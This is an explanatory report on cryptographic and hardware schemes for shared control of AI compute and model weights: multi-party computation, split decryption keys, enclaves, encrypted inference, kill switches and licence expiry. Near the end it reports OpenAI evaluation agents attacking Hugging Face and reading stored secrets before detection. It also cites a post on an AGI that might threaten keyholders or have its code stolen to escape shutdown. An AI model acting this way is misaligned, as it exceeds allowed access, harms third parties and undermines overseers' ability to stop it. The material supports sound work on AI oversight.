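Addition needs no messages once the parties have their shares, because each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product depends on combinations of shares that different parties hold. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues use Shamir's lines for this in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Suppose three servers hold shares of the secrets 2 and 3, on the lines 2 + x and 3 + 2x, and keep only remainders after division by 17.

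| Server | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The three products lie on a curve that passes through 6, the right answer, at x = 0. It takes three points to fix this curve, and the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 15 − 3 × 11 + 1 × 11 = 23, which leaves 6.

To keep the 6 secret, each server splits its own product along a new random line and sends a piece to each of the others. Every server then combines the pieces it holds using the same three weights. The servers now hold shares of 6 on a straight line, which they can use in the next step. Each multiplication therefore requires a round of messages between all the servers.

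A comparison takes many multiplications, because the size of a share says nothing about the size of the secret. Bogetoft and colleagues hide the number behind a random mask and then work out a single digit of it. They do this in binary, but a simplified decimal version shows the idea, with a modulus much larger than 1,000:

1. The developers compute shares of 1,899 minus their total. For a total of 880 this is 1,019. Its thousands digit is 1 if the total is below 900 and 0 if the total is between 900 and 1,899.
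2. They jointly generate a random mask, say 57,436, and hold each of its digits as shares, so that nobody knows it.
3. They add the mask to the 1,019 and announce the result, 58,455.
4. They subtract the mask again, digit by digit, using the shares. Taking 436 from 455 needs no borrowing, so the thousands digit is 8 − 7 = 1. They announce only this 1.

If the total were 950, the hidden number would be 949 and the announced one 58,385. Subtracting 436 from 385 requires borrowing 1 from the thousands place, so the thousands digit would be 8 − 7 − 1 = 0.

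Working out whether to borrow takes most of the messages. For 32-bit numbers, the protocol by Bogetoft and colleagues takes fewer than 20 rounds per comparison, while an earlier protocol took more than 100. If a round between continents takes 0.2 seconds, 20 rounds take four seconds, which is fast enough to check a cap every quarter. Running a large neural network this way takes far more work because it involves billions of multiplications.

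### Sugar beets and salaries

Danish farmers used this comparison method in an auction in January 2008. Bogetoft and colleagues believe it was the first large-scale practical use of MPC. The farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beets to Danisco, the only processor in the country. After the EU cut its support for beet growing, they needed a national auction to trade these contracts. They did not want Danisco to see their bids, which it could have used against them when it renegotiated prices. But Danisco administered the contracts, and some of them secured debts that farmers owed it, so nobody could run the auction without it.

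Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each ran one of three servers. The 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. The servers added up supply and demand in secret. They then repeatedly halved the range of prices until they found the one where supply met demand, which took about 12 comparisons. Each organisation's representative started the computation with a USB stick and a password. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

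Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, says the auction took about 30 minutes to run, most of it spent decrypting bids. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the auction itself. In test runs with random bids on the same three laptops, decryption began to take longer than the search for the price once there were around 500 bidders.

A study of wages in Boston required only adding up employers' pay totals. Each employer disguises its totals by adding large random numbers to them. Boston University receives the disguised totals, and only the Boston Women's Workforce Council can decrypt the random numbers. Together they can compute the sum for all employers, but neither can see one company's totals without the other's help. In 2017 the study covered 114 companies with 166,705 employees and found that for every dollar white men earned, white women earned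 75 cents and black women earned 52 cents. Lapets and colleagues do not give a running time.

Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to extend the method to the whole state, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*. A state law now requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit pay data. This is a closer model for compute reporting than the Danish auction, because employers have to take part.

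MPC can lose its protection when one person administers all the servers. In a 2011 Estonian project, a technology trade association used MPC to compare its members' finances, with servers at three different companies. But according to Talviste, the same person administered all three servers and could have put the original figures back together. The association used the system twice, then decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

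### Matching registers and counting votes

Two governments that each keep a register of AI chips might want to know whether any chip appears in both, which would mean one of them is claiming hardware it does not have. Exchanging hashes of the serial numbers could expose both registers. Serial numbers are short and follow a pattern, so either government could hash every plausible one and reconstruct the other's list.

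With MPC, two governments can subtract one chip's serial number from another's without revealing either, multiply the difference by a random number that neither government knows, and announce the product. The product, taken modulo a prime, is zero if the serial numbers match and otherwise a random number that reveals only that they differ. Comparing every pair in two registers of a million chips would take a trillion multiplications. If each government sorts its own list first, they can merge the lists with about 22 million secret comparisons and then check only neighbouring entries for matches.

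Estonia has linked registers of this size. In 2015 researchers combined about 16 million tax records with 200,000 education records to find out whether students with jobs took longer to graduate. The finance ministry's IT centre, the state's information system authority and the software company Cybernetica each ran a server on its own premises.

A secret ballot works much like the compute cap. Each of seven signatories enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the computation reveals only whether the total is at least 5. A signatory could cheat by entering 5 instead of 1, so the group first checks that each vote v satisfies v(v − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.

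Keeping votes secret could protect a small regulator from retaliation by a powerful developer or government. But it gives up the accountability of a multisignature, and the secrecy is incomplete. If a motion needs five of seven votes and fails with four, the four who voted yes could tell each other how they voted and conclude that the other three all voted no.

A chip also needs a signature, so a ballot result alone is not enough. If the signatories sign separately after the vote, whether each one signs may reveal how they voted. They could promise in advance to follow the ballot result when signing. Producing a threshold signature within the same computation as the ballot would be more secure but harder to build.

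### What an answer gives away

MPC cannot hide what the parties can deduce from the result. If only two developers take part, with 320 and 150 units, each can subtract its own figure from the total of 470 to get the other's. With three, any two can pool their figures to work out the third's.

If A learns only that the total is below 900, it can work out that B and C together used less than 580, but not that they used 560. But if A could repeat the test with any cap it liked, it could find any total between 0 and 999 in ten tests, because each answer halves the range. A change of membership can also reveal a developer's exact figure. If the total rises from 880 to 1,100 when a fourth developer joins and the others' figures stay the same, the newcomer must have used 220.

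Removing names from the records does not solve this. Bogetoft and colleagues considered a cheaper design in which one server would see all the bids without knowing who had made them. They rejected it because the bids would have shown how much farmers wanted to trade at prices other than the one the auction set, which would be valuable to a monopolist. A list of training runs without names would be even easier to interpret, since few companies could have carried out the largest. The signatories should therefore agree on the exact questions, and how often anyone may ask them, before the developers enter any data.

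### Parties that cheat or walk out

A protocol with semi-honest security keeps inputs secret from parties that follow the rules but study every message they receive. Malicious security also protects against parties that break the rules, for instance by sending false shares. Many protocols assume an honest majority, in which more than half of the parties follow the rules and do not pool their data with those that break them.

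The Danish auction and the Boston study both used semi-honest protocols. Such a protocol suited the auction because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of sabotage. Using one among rival governments would be reckless. If the true total were 950, A could announce a column sum 100 too low, and the group would conclude that the total was 850.

One defence is a secret multiplier that the parties hold only as shares. If the multiplier is 7, the parties also hold shares of 7 times each figure, so a total of 950 should come with a check value of 6,650. To lower the total by 100 without being caught, A would also have to lower the check value by 700, but it doesn't know the multiplier. Real systems use a multiplier that is too large to guess.

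When the check fails, the honest parties abort, meaning they stop without accepting a result. A cheating party can't change the answer, but it can still prevent the others from getting one. In the compute example, C could wait until A and B had announced 354 and 231, add its own 295, and see the total before anyone else. If it disliked the total, it could disconnect and blame a fault. Any party that can force an abort has a veto over the decision, whatever threshold the signatories agreed on. Danisco also had a veto, since each multiplication needed all three servers.

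Under a protocol with guaranteed output, the honest parties get the result whatever the others do. In general this requires an honest majority and a way to ensure that everyone receives the same message. Guaranteed output is therefore impossible for most computations between two parties. The remaining parties must also be able to finish without the missing parties' shares, which rules out additive sharing because it needs every share. If seven servers use Shamir shares on a degree-3 polynomial, any four can rebuild the missing three servers' shares and continue, but any four could also combine their shares to read everyone's inputs.

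A less demanding solution is a protocol that identifies whoever causes it to abort, combined with a rule that this party has failed the check. Only that party's chips would then lose their licences. A party could no longer hide a breach or shut down a rival by quitting the protocol, though one that had suffered a real power cut would need a chance to try again.

### False figures

Malicious security protects the computation, but C could still enter 110 units instead of 410 and pass every check. Companies can also enter wrong figures by mistake, and Lapets and colleagues found that these errors were often impossible to correct afterwards because nobody could see which company had made them.

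The Danish auction worked without checking whether bids were truthful, but farmers had little reason to lie. A farmer who overstated how much he wanted to buy might have ended up with contracts he could not use. A developer close to a compute cap, however, benefits from hiding compute, so the signatories need evidence from outside the computation.

Signed meter readings would be the most direct evidence. Each chip would count its operations and sign the count, and the multi-party computation would accept only signed figures. According to Ansari, on-chip meters still need research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

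Until such meters exist, the signatories could use cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many hours each customer uses each chip. A developer could enter the compute it claims to have used, the cloud company could enter the chip-hours it billed, and the computation would reveal only whether the two figures were compatible. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud bills to check against, but its electricity supplier records its power use. Power use can expose a large computation, but Ansari warns that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

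Inspectors could check the records themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which data centres keep a register of their jobs, and a data centre that all sides trust repeats part of a declared job to confirm that the job took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a computing cluster's network cables and records the traffic, so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared jobs. Neither method helps with undeclared data centres, which inspectors have to find by other means, such as infrared images of their waste heat.

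The disguised numbers from the signing example can show how a zero-knowledge proof works. There, 14 was the disguised form of the secret 5. To prove that it knows the secret, a developer takes these steps:

1. It picks a random number, 7, and publishes it in disguise, as 72.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The developer answers with 7 + 4 × 5 = 27, which leaves 10 after division by 17.
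4. The checker confirms that 8¹⁰ and 72 × 14⁴ leave the same remainder after division by 103. Both leave 93.

The random 7 hides the 5 in the answer. A developer who did not know the 5 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 17 here and practically zero with numbers of realistic size.

Proofs about AI apply this principle to very long calculations. The developer first publishes a commitment, a disguised version of its data and model that it cannot change later. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the developer can then prove that it trained the model correctly on that dataset with a particular algorithm, or that a particular model produced a given answer, without revealing the model's weights. A proof of training could confirm how much compute a declared run used, but it could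 not rule out a second, undeclared run. Ansari counts proofs of training among the least mature mechanisms.

A trusted execution environment could check the developers' logs faster than MPC or a zero-knowledge proof, and attestation would show which code had run, as the forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains. But the logs come from outside that environment and may be false. Bogetoft and colleagues add that a secure box still holds all the private data in readable form, and somebody has to install it, update it and back it up.

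| Remedy | What it can confirm | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed meter readings | How much work each metered chip did | Chips with no meter or a tampered one |
| Inspections and repeated jobs | That declared hardware and jobs are real | Sites that inspectors do not find |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a declared calculation happened as described | Runs that the developer does not mention |
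| TEEs | That an approved program processed the records | False records and flaws in the processor |

For a compute cap, the best combination is probably signed readings from declared chips, inspectors who search for undeclared ones, and MPC to add up the results. A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful when the signatories want to know how a developer trained a particular model.

### Pilots on AI models

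No public trial appears to have used MPC to add up developers' training compute. The recent pilots on AI oversight tested how models behave, and they used enclaves (TEEs).

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for the secret material. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of biology questions. Both organisations had to approve the test code before the enclave would run it, so neither could start the test alone. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, all but 71 seconds of it spent preparing and approving the test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the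 evaluation.

Trask and colleagues report that the enclave itself caused a slowdown of less than 5%, which helps explain why the pilots did not use MPC. They also found that the approval process showed participants a lot of technical detail, and that participants wanted something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test of a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind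 could not see the prompts or the responses. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on the pilot, says the AVERI test ran on Nvidia H100 chips in Google's own cloud. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the enclave to keep their prompts from the company that owned both the model and the data centre.

The US government has also begun working on such tests. In March 2026, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) reported a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

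These tests are also vulnerable to false inputs, because a company could submit a safe model and sell a different one. Beers and Toner suggest that future systems could include a check for such a swap. They also point out that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the model's owner could refuse any question from researchers. Cryptography cannot remove that veto, so they propose legislation requiring owners to cooperate with important research.

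## Keeping a model unusable without several parties

A lock on chips has no effect on a model that someone copies to chips without the lock. The signatories can also lock the model itself, so that its weights are useless without their approval. They could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key, release that key only into a TEE, or keep the weights in shares and compute every answer by MPC. Encryption and TEEs already work with large models. MPC protects the weights better, but it is about a thousand times slower than ordinary computation, or more.

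### Splitting the decryption key

A developer can encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, then encrypt that key so that at least k of the n signatories must cooperate to recover it. To illustrate with the numbers from the signing example, the group's public key was 14, and A and B held the shares 8 and 11 of the secret, 5.

1. The developer picks a random number, 3, and raises 14 to that power. This leaves 66 after division by 103, and the developer encrypts the weights with 66 as the key. Next to the encrypted file it stores the disguised form of the 3, which is 100.
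2. To unlock the file, A multiplies its share by 2, as it did when signing, and raises 100 to the resulting 16th power. This leaves 34.
3. B's share times −1 is −11, or 6 modulo 17. B raises 100 to the 6th power, which leaves 8.
4. The product of 34 and 8 is 272, which leaves 66, the key to the weights.

The signatories decrypt a model with their separate key shares and never assemble the full secret key, so the same group can guard many models and unlock one without exposing the others. A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot use the model.

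But a computer needs readable weights in its memory to answer a question, and its operator can save a copy of them. Once the signatories have unlocked the weights, they can no longer stop the model, because the operator does not need to ask them again. Splitting the key therefore suits a backup or a finished model awaiting a decision on its release, but not a model in daily use.

### Releasing the key into a TEE

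The signatories can keep control for longer if the key goes only to a program they have all approved. The operator starts this program in a TEE, and each signatory checks its attestation. A and B then encrypt their contributions, the 34 and the 8, so only this program can read them. The program multiplies the two numbers, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, and answers questions until the session ends. Then it erases the key and the weights.

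If a session lasts an hour, signatories who refuse to renew it may have to wait an hour for the model to stop. The program could instead require approval before answering each question. This would stop the model sooner, but the signatories' machines would have to be reachable all the time. The operator can always stop the model by cutting the power.

Any k signatories who collude can send their contributions to an ordinary computer, which would keep the weights. An operator who manages to read the TEE's memory during one approved session can also keep them, without the signatories' help.

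Running a model in a TEE slows it modestly. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an overhead of 11.2% to 38.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (weights), on an Nvidia H200 chip with its TEE switched on. The overhead fell as the inputs grew longer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks that found an overhead of less than 7%. The method also works with bigger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested it on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

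### A leased model with one off-switch

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, and Mithril Security, a startup, built a working example in 2023. They imagined a "custodian" that owns a powerful model and a "borrower" that runs it on its own premises. According to Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the custodian wanted to hide the weights from the borrower, measure how much the borrower used the model, and have a "non-removable off-switch". Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the demonstration worked:

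1. The custodian supplies a server with an Intel processor that has a TEE. The server starts with no model on it.
2. The program in the TEE contacts the custodian's own server and proves by attestation that it is the approved code.
3. The two agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model.
4. Before each answer, the program checks with the custodian that the user has not exceeded a set number of queries. If the user has, the custodian can grant more or refuse.
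5. To stop the model, the custodian shuts down its own server. The program in the TEE can no longer get approval, so it refuses every further query.

This is a dead-man's switch, because a broken connection stops the model just as a deliberate shutdown does. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model. The Future of Life Institute warns that the system is not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Using an ordinary processor slows a model more than the TEE does. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that small language models ran about 14 times slower in a TEE on an ordinary processor than on an unprotected AI chip, and 13 times slower on the same processor without a TEE.

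Only the custodian holds the switch. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could lease models to allies in this way, which would let Washington cut off an ally by itself. Engineers could change the program to require approval from, say, five of seven signatories before each session. That would protect the borrower from a custodian acting alone, but the custodian would still have a readable copy of the model and could run it without anyone's approval.

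### Keeping the weights in shares

With MPC, each signatory runs a server that holds one share of every weight, and the servers compute each answer together. Once someone has split the weights and destroyed the original, no machine holds them in readable form. The signatories can also stop the model within moments by taking enough servers offline that the calculation cannot continue.

However, fewer servers may be needed to steal the model than to run it. Suppose seven servers hold Shamir shares on curves of degree 2, so that any three can rebuild the weights. Multiplying two secrets gives a curve of degree 4, which takes five points to determine. Running the model under the protocol therefore takes five servers, but any three that collude can rebuild the weights and run the model on their own from then on.

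Additive shares avoid this, since a thief would need all seven, but then any one server can stop the model by itself.

| | Split key | Key released into a TEE | Weights in seven Shamir shares, as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where readable weights exist | In the operator's memory | Inside the TEE during a session | Nowhere, after the split |
| Who can stop the model | Only the operator, after the first release | n − k + 1 signatories, or the operator | Any three servers |
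| How fast | At once, if the operator agrees | At the end of the session, or at the next query | During the current answer |
| What collusion achieves | k signatories can unlock the weights for anyone | k signatories can send the key to an unprotected machine | Three servers can rebuild the weights for good |

MPC can also hide misuse from a regulator that runs one of the servers. If the servers see only shares of the users' questions and the model's answers, the regulator can stop the model but cannot tell when it should. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) acknowledges that private computation may make abuse harder to monitor, and suggests limits on use and audits at the point where users receive the answers. The signatories to a shared lock could also agree to let one another read the questions and answers, and keep only the weights and intermediate results secret.

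### One layer of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of similar layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token (*MOAI*, 2026). Each layer computes which earlier tokens matter to the current one, adds information from them, and transforms the result.

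| Step in the layer | What the servers do | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Add the layer's input back to its output | Each adds its own shares | None |
| Multiply by secret weights | Multiply a list by a large table of weights | One round, but a lot of data |
| Score the earlier tokens | Multiply pairs of secret lists | One round, with more data for longer texts |
| Turn the scores into proportions (softmax) | Compare, take exponentials, divide | Many rounds |
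| Pass numbers through a smooth curve (GELU) | Compare to find the right part of the curve, then multiply | Many rounds |
| Rescale the numbers | Compute an average and an inverse square root | Many rounds |

A common way to multiply uses random numbers that the servers receive in advance. Say two servers hold shares of a weight, 6, and an input, 7, and keep only remainders after division by 101. They also hold shares of two random numbers, 2 and 4, and of their product, 8. They subtract the random numbers from the secrets and announce the differences, 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 4 = 3. The product they want is

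6 × 7 = 8 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 42.

Each server can compute its share of this sum without help from the others, because every term is either public or a secret times a public number. The announced 4 and 3 reveal nothing as long as the 2 and the other 4 stay secret and the servers never reuse them.

Softmax is much harder. It turns scores such as 2, 1 and 0 into proportions of 67%, 24% and 9%. Systems usually find the largest score first, which keeps the later numbers in a manageable range. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven stages of secret comparisons, arranged like a knockout tournament, and each comparison needs several rounds of messages, as it did for the compute cap. The servers then use more multiplications to approximate exponentials and a division.

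On an ordinary computer, the large multiplications take most of the time and softmax takes little. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, explain that cryptography reverses this. Many projects therefore speed up their systems by replacing softmax and GELU with simpler functions, which changes the model slightly.

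With so many rounds of messages, the distance between the servers matters. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, tested BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, on two servers. They measured the computation and estimated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. On links that could carry 50 gigabytes a second, processing 128 tokens took 5.2 seconds with a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds, as between machines in one building, and 182 seconds with a round trip of 70 milliseconds. The extra 177 seconds equal about 2,500 round trips, or 210 for each of the model's 12 layers.

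Huang and colleagues treat the slower network as the realistic one, because servers in the same building or under the same provider are hardly independent. A switch shared between governments would have the same problem. Putting its servers in different countries would make collusion and seizure harder, but it would also delay every round of communication.

### How long a token takes

In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters under MPC. It used three servers and took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

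Recent systems are much faster, at least under favourable conditions. Ma and colleagues ran Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two servers with one AI chip each. One pass through the model, which produces one token, took 5.6 to 10.6 seconds for texts of 16 to 64 tokens. They used function secret sharing, which moves much of the work into keys prepared in advance so that the servers exchange fewer messages later.

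The servers can use these keys only once, and one pass needed between 69 and 160 gigabytes of them. At one gigabyte a second, sending them would take 69 to 160 seconds, far longer than the pass itself. The design also assumes a dealer who creates the keys. A dealer who kept the random numbers inside them could combine those numbers with one server's messages and read the secret values, so the signatories would have to divide the dealer's job among themselves as well.

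Ma and colleagues kept the users' inputs secret but left the weights public. A shared lock has to hide the weights too, which adds traffic to every multiplication by them. Their servers also had a fast connection. For BERT-Base, they measured 1.1 seconds on that connection but projected 9.9 seconds over a link with a 4-millisecond round trip. Servers a few hundred kilometres apart can achieve that round trip, but servers on different continents cannot.

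Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model to run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. That was in 2024, and public models have since passed a trillion parameters. One system ran a model with 70 billion, but it encrypted only part of the computation. Das and colleagues also estimated the resources three of the best-known designs would need for larger models by extending each design's published figures. Sigma uses two servers and a dealer, BumbleBee uses two parties, and NEXUS relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data.

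| Time per token | 7–13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, without preparing keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| BumbleBee | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An ordinary computer with several AI chips produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds. At Sigma's projected speed, a 500-token answer would take 16 hours. The projections are rough because they extend results from much smaller models. Even the published figures are hard to compare. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives about 8 minutes for BumbleBee, rather than 14. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems.

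Faster processors alone would not solve the problem. Of the designs for which Das and colleagues made projections, those in which servers exchange data would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token at 70 billion parameters. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, the transfer alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token.

A lock shared by rivals would probably be slower still. Of the 62 systems, 55 have only semi-honest security, which assumes that every party follows the rules, and four protect against parties that break them. The tests described here on models with billions of parameters involved only two or three parties. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the quickest test with a small model took 72 milliseconds with two parties, 108 with three and 158 with four, even without network delays. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with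 11 to 63 parties, so large groups are possible in principle, but nobody appears to have run a large language model with seven parties.

Training under MPC is even further away. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports on prompt tuning, which adjusts a short list of numbers placed before the user's text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Over a slow network, its method cut the time for each update from 7,287 seconds to 211. Ten thousand updates would still take 24 days, and training a model from scratch changes every weight. Das and colleagues give a range for how much MPC slows producing answers, with a thousandfold at the low end. The same slowdown would turn a three-month training run into one of 250 years. For now, a developer would have to train the model in readable form and split the weights afterwards.

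### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids most of the network traffic because a single computer can do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers, but it requires more computation. Each operation adds a little random noise to the numbers, and the computer has to run a computationally demanding cleaning step before the noise corrupts the result. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) produced a token from Llama-3-8B in less than 100 seconds on an AI chip.

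Their system encrypts the user's question but leaves the weights readable on the server, so it would not lock the model. To lock it, the developer would have to encrypt the weights too, and the signatories would jointly decrypt each answer. An operator could then run the model as often as it liked but could not read the answers without the signatories. The signatories would also need proof that they were decrypting an answer. Otherwise the operator could pass off a piece of the encrypted weights as an answer and get it back in readable form.

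The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes a switch of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers would train and run the AI entirely under FHE. A set number of custodians would have to combine their key shares before anyone could send it a message or read its reply. The program that combined the shares would be obfuscated, or scrambled so that people could run it without learning the secrets inside it.

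The custodians would watch the AI's inputs and outputs. If the AI behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable. With a 5-of-7 threshold, three custodians could do this. The AI could then no longer understand the world or act on it, but a mistaken shutdown would also be permanent.

The author lists many of the plan's weaknesses, including the enormous amount of computation it requires, the delay from sending every message through the custodians, and the difficulty of recognising bad behaviour. One reply argues that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing, and that "the shutdown switch was never the weak part". An AI might persuade people that it was harmless, threaten the keyholders, or get a rival company to steal its code. Another reply points out that the custodians are the plan's weakest point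 because they have to read the AI's decrypted messages.

The post accepts that people are the weakest link but argues that a physical switch cannot stop a stolen copy from running, whereas encrypted weights are useless to a thief. Cutting the power is simpler for a model that runs in one building, and it does not depend on unproven cryptography. Encryption adds protection if the model might leave the building, but releasing the key into a TEE provides much of that protection with a tiny fraction of the overhead. The post also proposes keeping the custodians anonymous so that nobody can threaten them, but that would make it very hard for an auditor to check that seven custodians were seven independent people.

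### Copies and imitations

None of these locks can affect a readable copy that someone made earlier, so they cannot secure a model whose weights the developer has already published. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. During training, a developer saves many intermediate versions in case the computers fail. Any of these could remain in a backup after the signatories lock the final version, and the developer cannot prove that it has deleted them all.

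The signatories would have to encrypt the model before a readable copy existed outside protected hardware. Training could take place inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) that encrypted every saved version with the signatories' public key. The signatories would not need to take part each time, because anyone can encrypt a file with a public key. But the developer's researchers could then examine their own model only through programs the signatories had approved. This would slow their work, and most companies would resist it.

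The locks also leave the model's answers readable to its users. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. The imitation may be weaker, but it could still have the ability that worried the signatories, and it would keep working after they stopped the original.

A query limit like the one in Mithril's demonstration would slow distillation. MPC would slow it even without a set limit, because a single copy of a model that took 115 seconds per token could produce only about 750 tokens a day. A model in a TEE runs at close to normal speed, so the signatories would have to set limits and look for users who spread their queries over many accounts. Once an imitation exists, the signatories can stop it only through the chips it runs on or the people who operate it.

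## Stopping a system in an emergency

Locked chips and models keep running until somebody notices a problem and enough signatories act on it. A stop has five stages: detecting the problem, informing the signatories, reaching a decision, sending it to the machines, and waiting for it to take effect. A faster lock would have made little difference when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because detection took more than eight days and responders began stopping the agents less than six hours later.

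### How long a refused licence lasts

A licence keeps working after the signatories decide not to renew it. Suppose it lasts T days and they decide x days after the last renewal. The chips then run for another T − x days. If the decision is equally likely to come at any moment between renewals, x averages T/2, so the average wait is

T − T/2 = T/2,

and the longest is T. A weekly licence therefore takes 3.5 days on average to lapse.

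Renewing early protects against late signatures but lengthens the wait before the chips stop. If signatories renew a seven-day licence every five days, the chips run for two to seven days after a decision to refuse renewal, or 4.5 days on average. That average assumes the decision comes at a random time in the cycle. An owner who knew the schedule could break the rules just after a renewal and have most of the week.

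### The attack on Hugging Face

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's incident report and are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
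| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises the alert that leads to the agents |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

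Sources disagree about when the attack began. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start to 9 July, based on Hugging Face's account. By then the agents were preparing the attack on other companies' services, but they did not get into Hugging Face's own systems until 11 July.

The alert came on 19 July, eight days and seven hours after that first entry, and responders began the shutdown five hours and 34 minutes later. Detection therefore took 97% of the time between the first entry and the start of the shutdown. Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

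The last few hours also mattered, because within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Shared control might have helped if signatories had refused a licence at one of the earlier warnings. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised an alert, which would have given them a third opportunity to refuse. The table shows the chance that the licence would have lapsed before the agents entered Hugging Face, assuming signatories refused immediately.

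| Moment of refusal | Time left before the breach | Weekly licence | Daily licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | About two weeks | Certain | Certain |
| Security incident of 5 July | 5.4 days | 77% | Certain |
| Alert from the new monitoring | Just over a day | About 15% | Certain, but only just |
| Alert of 19 July | None | None | None |

The signatories might have made the same choice as OpenAI's staff on 27 June, since they would have seen only unusual activity inside a test. A weekly licence would have expired soon enough for them to act on that warning, but only if someone had taken it seriously.

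### Shorter licences and automatic triggers

Shortening a licence proportionally shortens the wait for it to expire, but creates more chances to miss a renewal. If five of seven signatories must approve each renewal and each is available 95% of the time, 0.4% of renewals fail. That is about one failure in five years with weekly licences, 1.4 a year with daily ones and 33 a year with hourly ones.

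A stop command avoids this tradeoff if the owner is willing to obey. OpenAI wanted to stop its agents once it understood the alert, so an order from the signatories would have worked without waiting for a licence to lapse. The signatories could use stop commands for ordinary emergencies and keep weekly licences for owners who ignore the commands.

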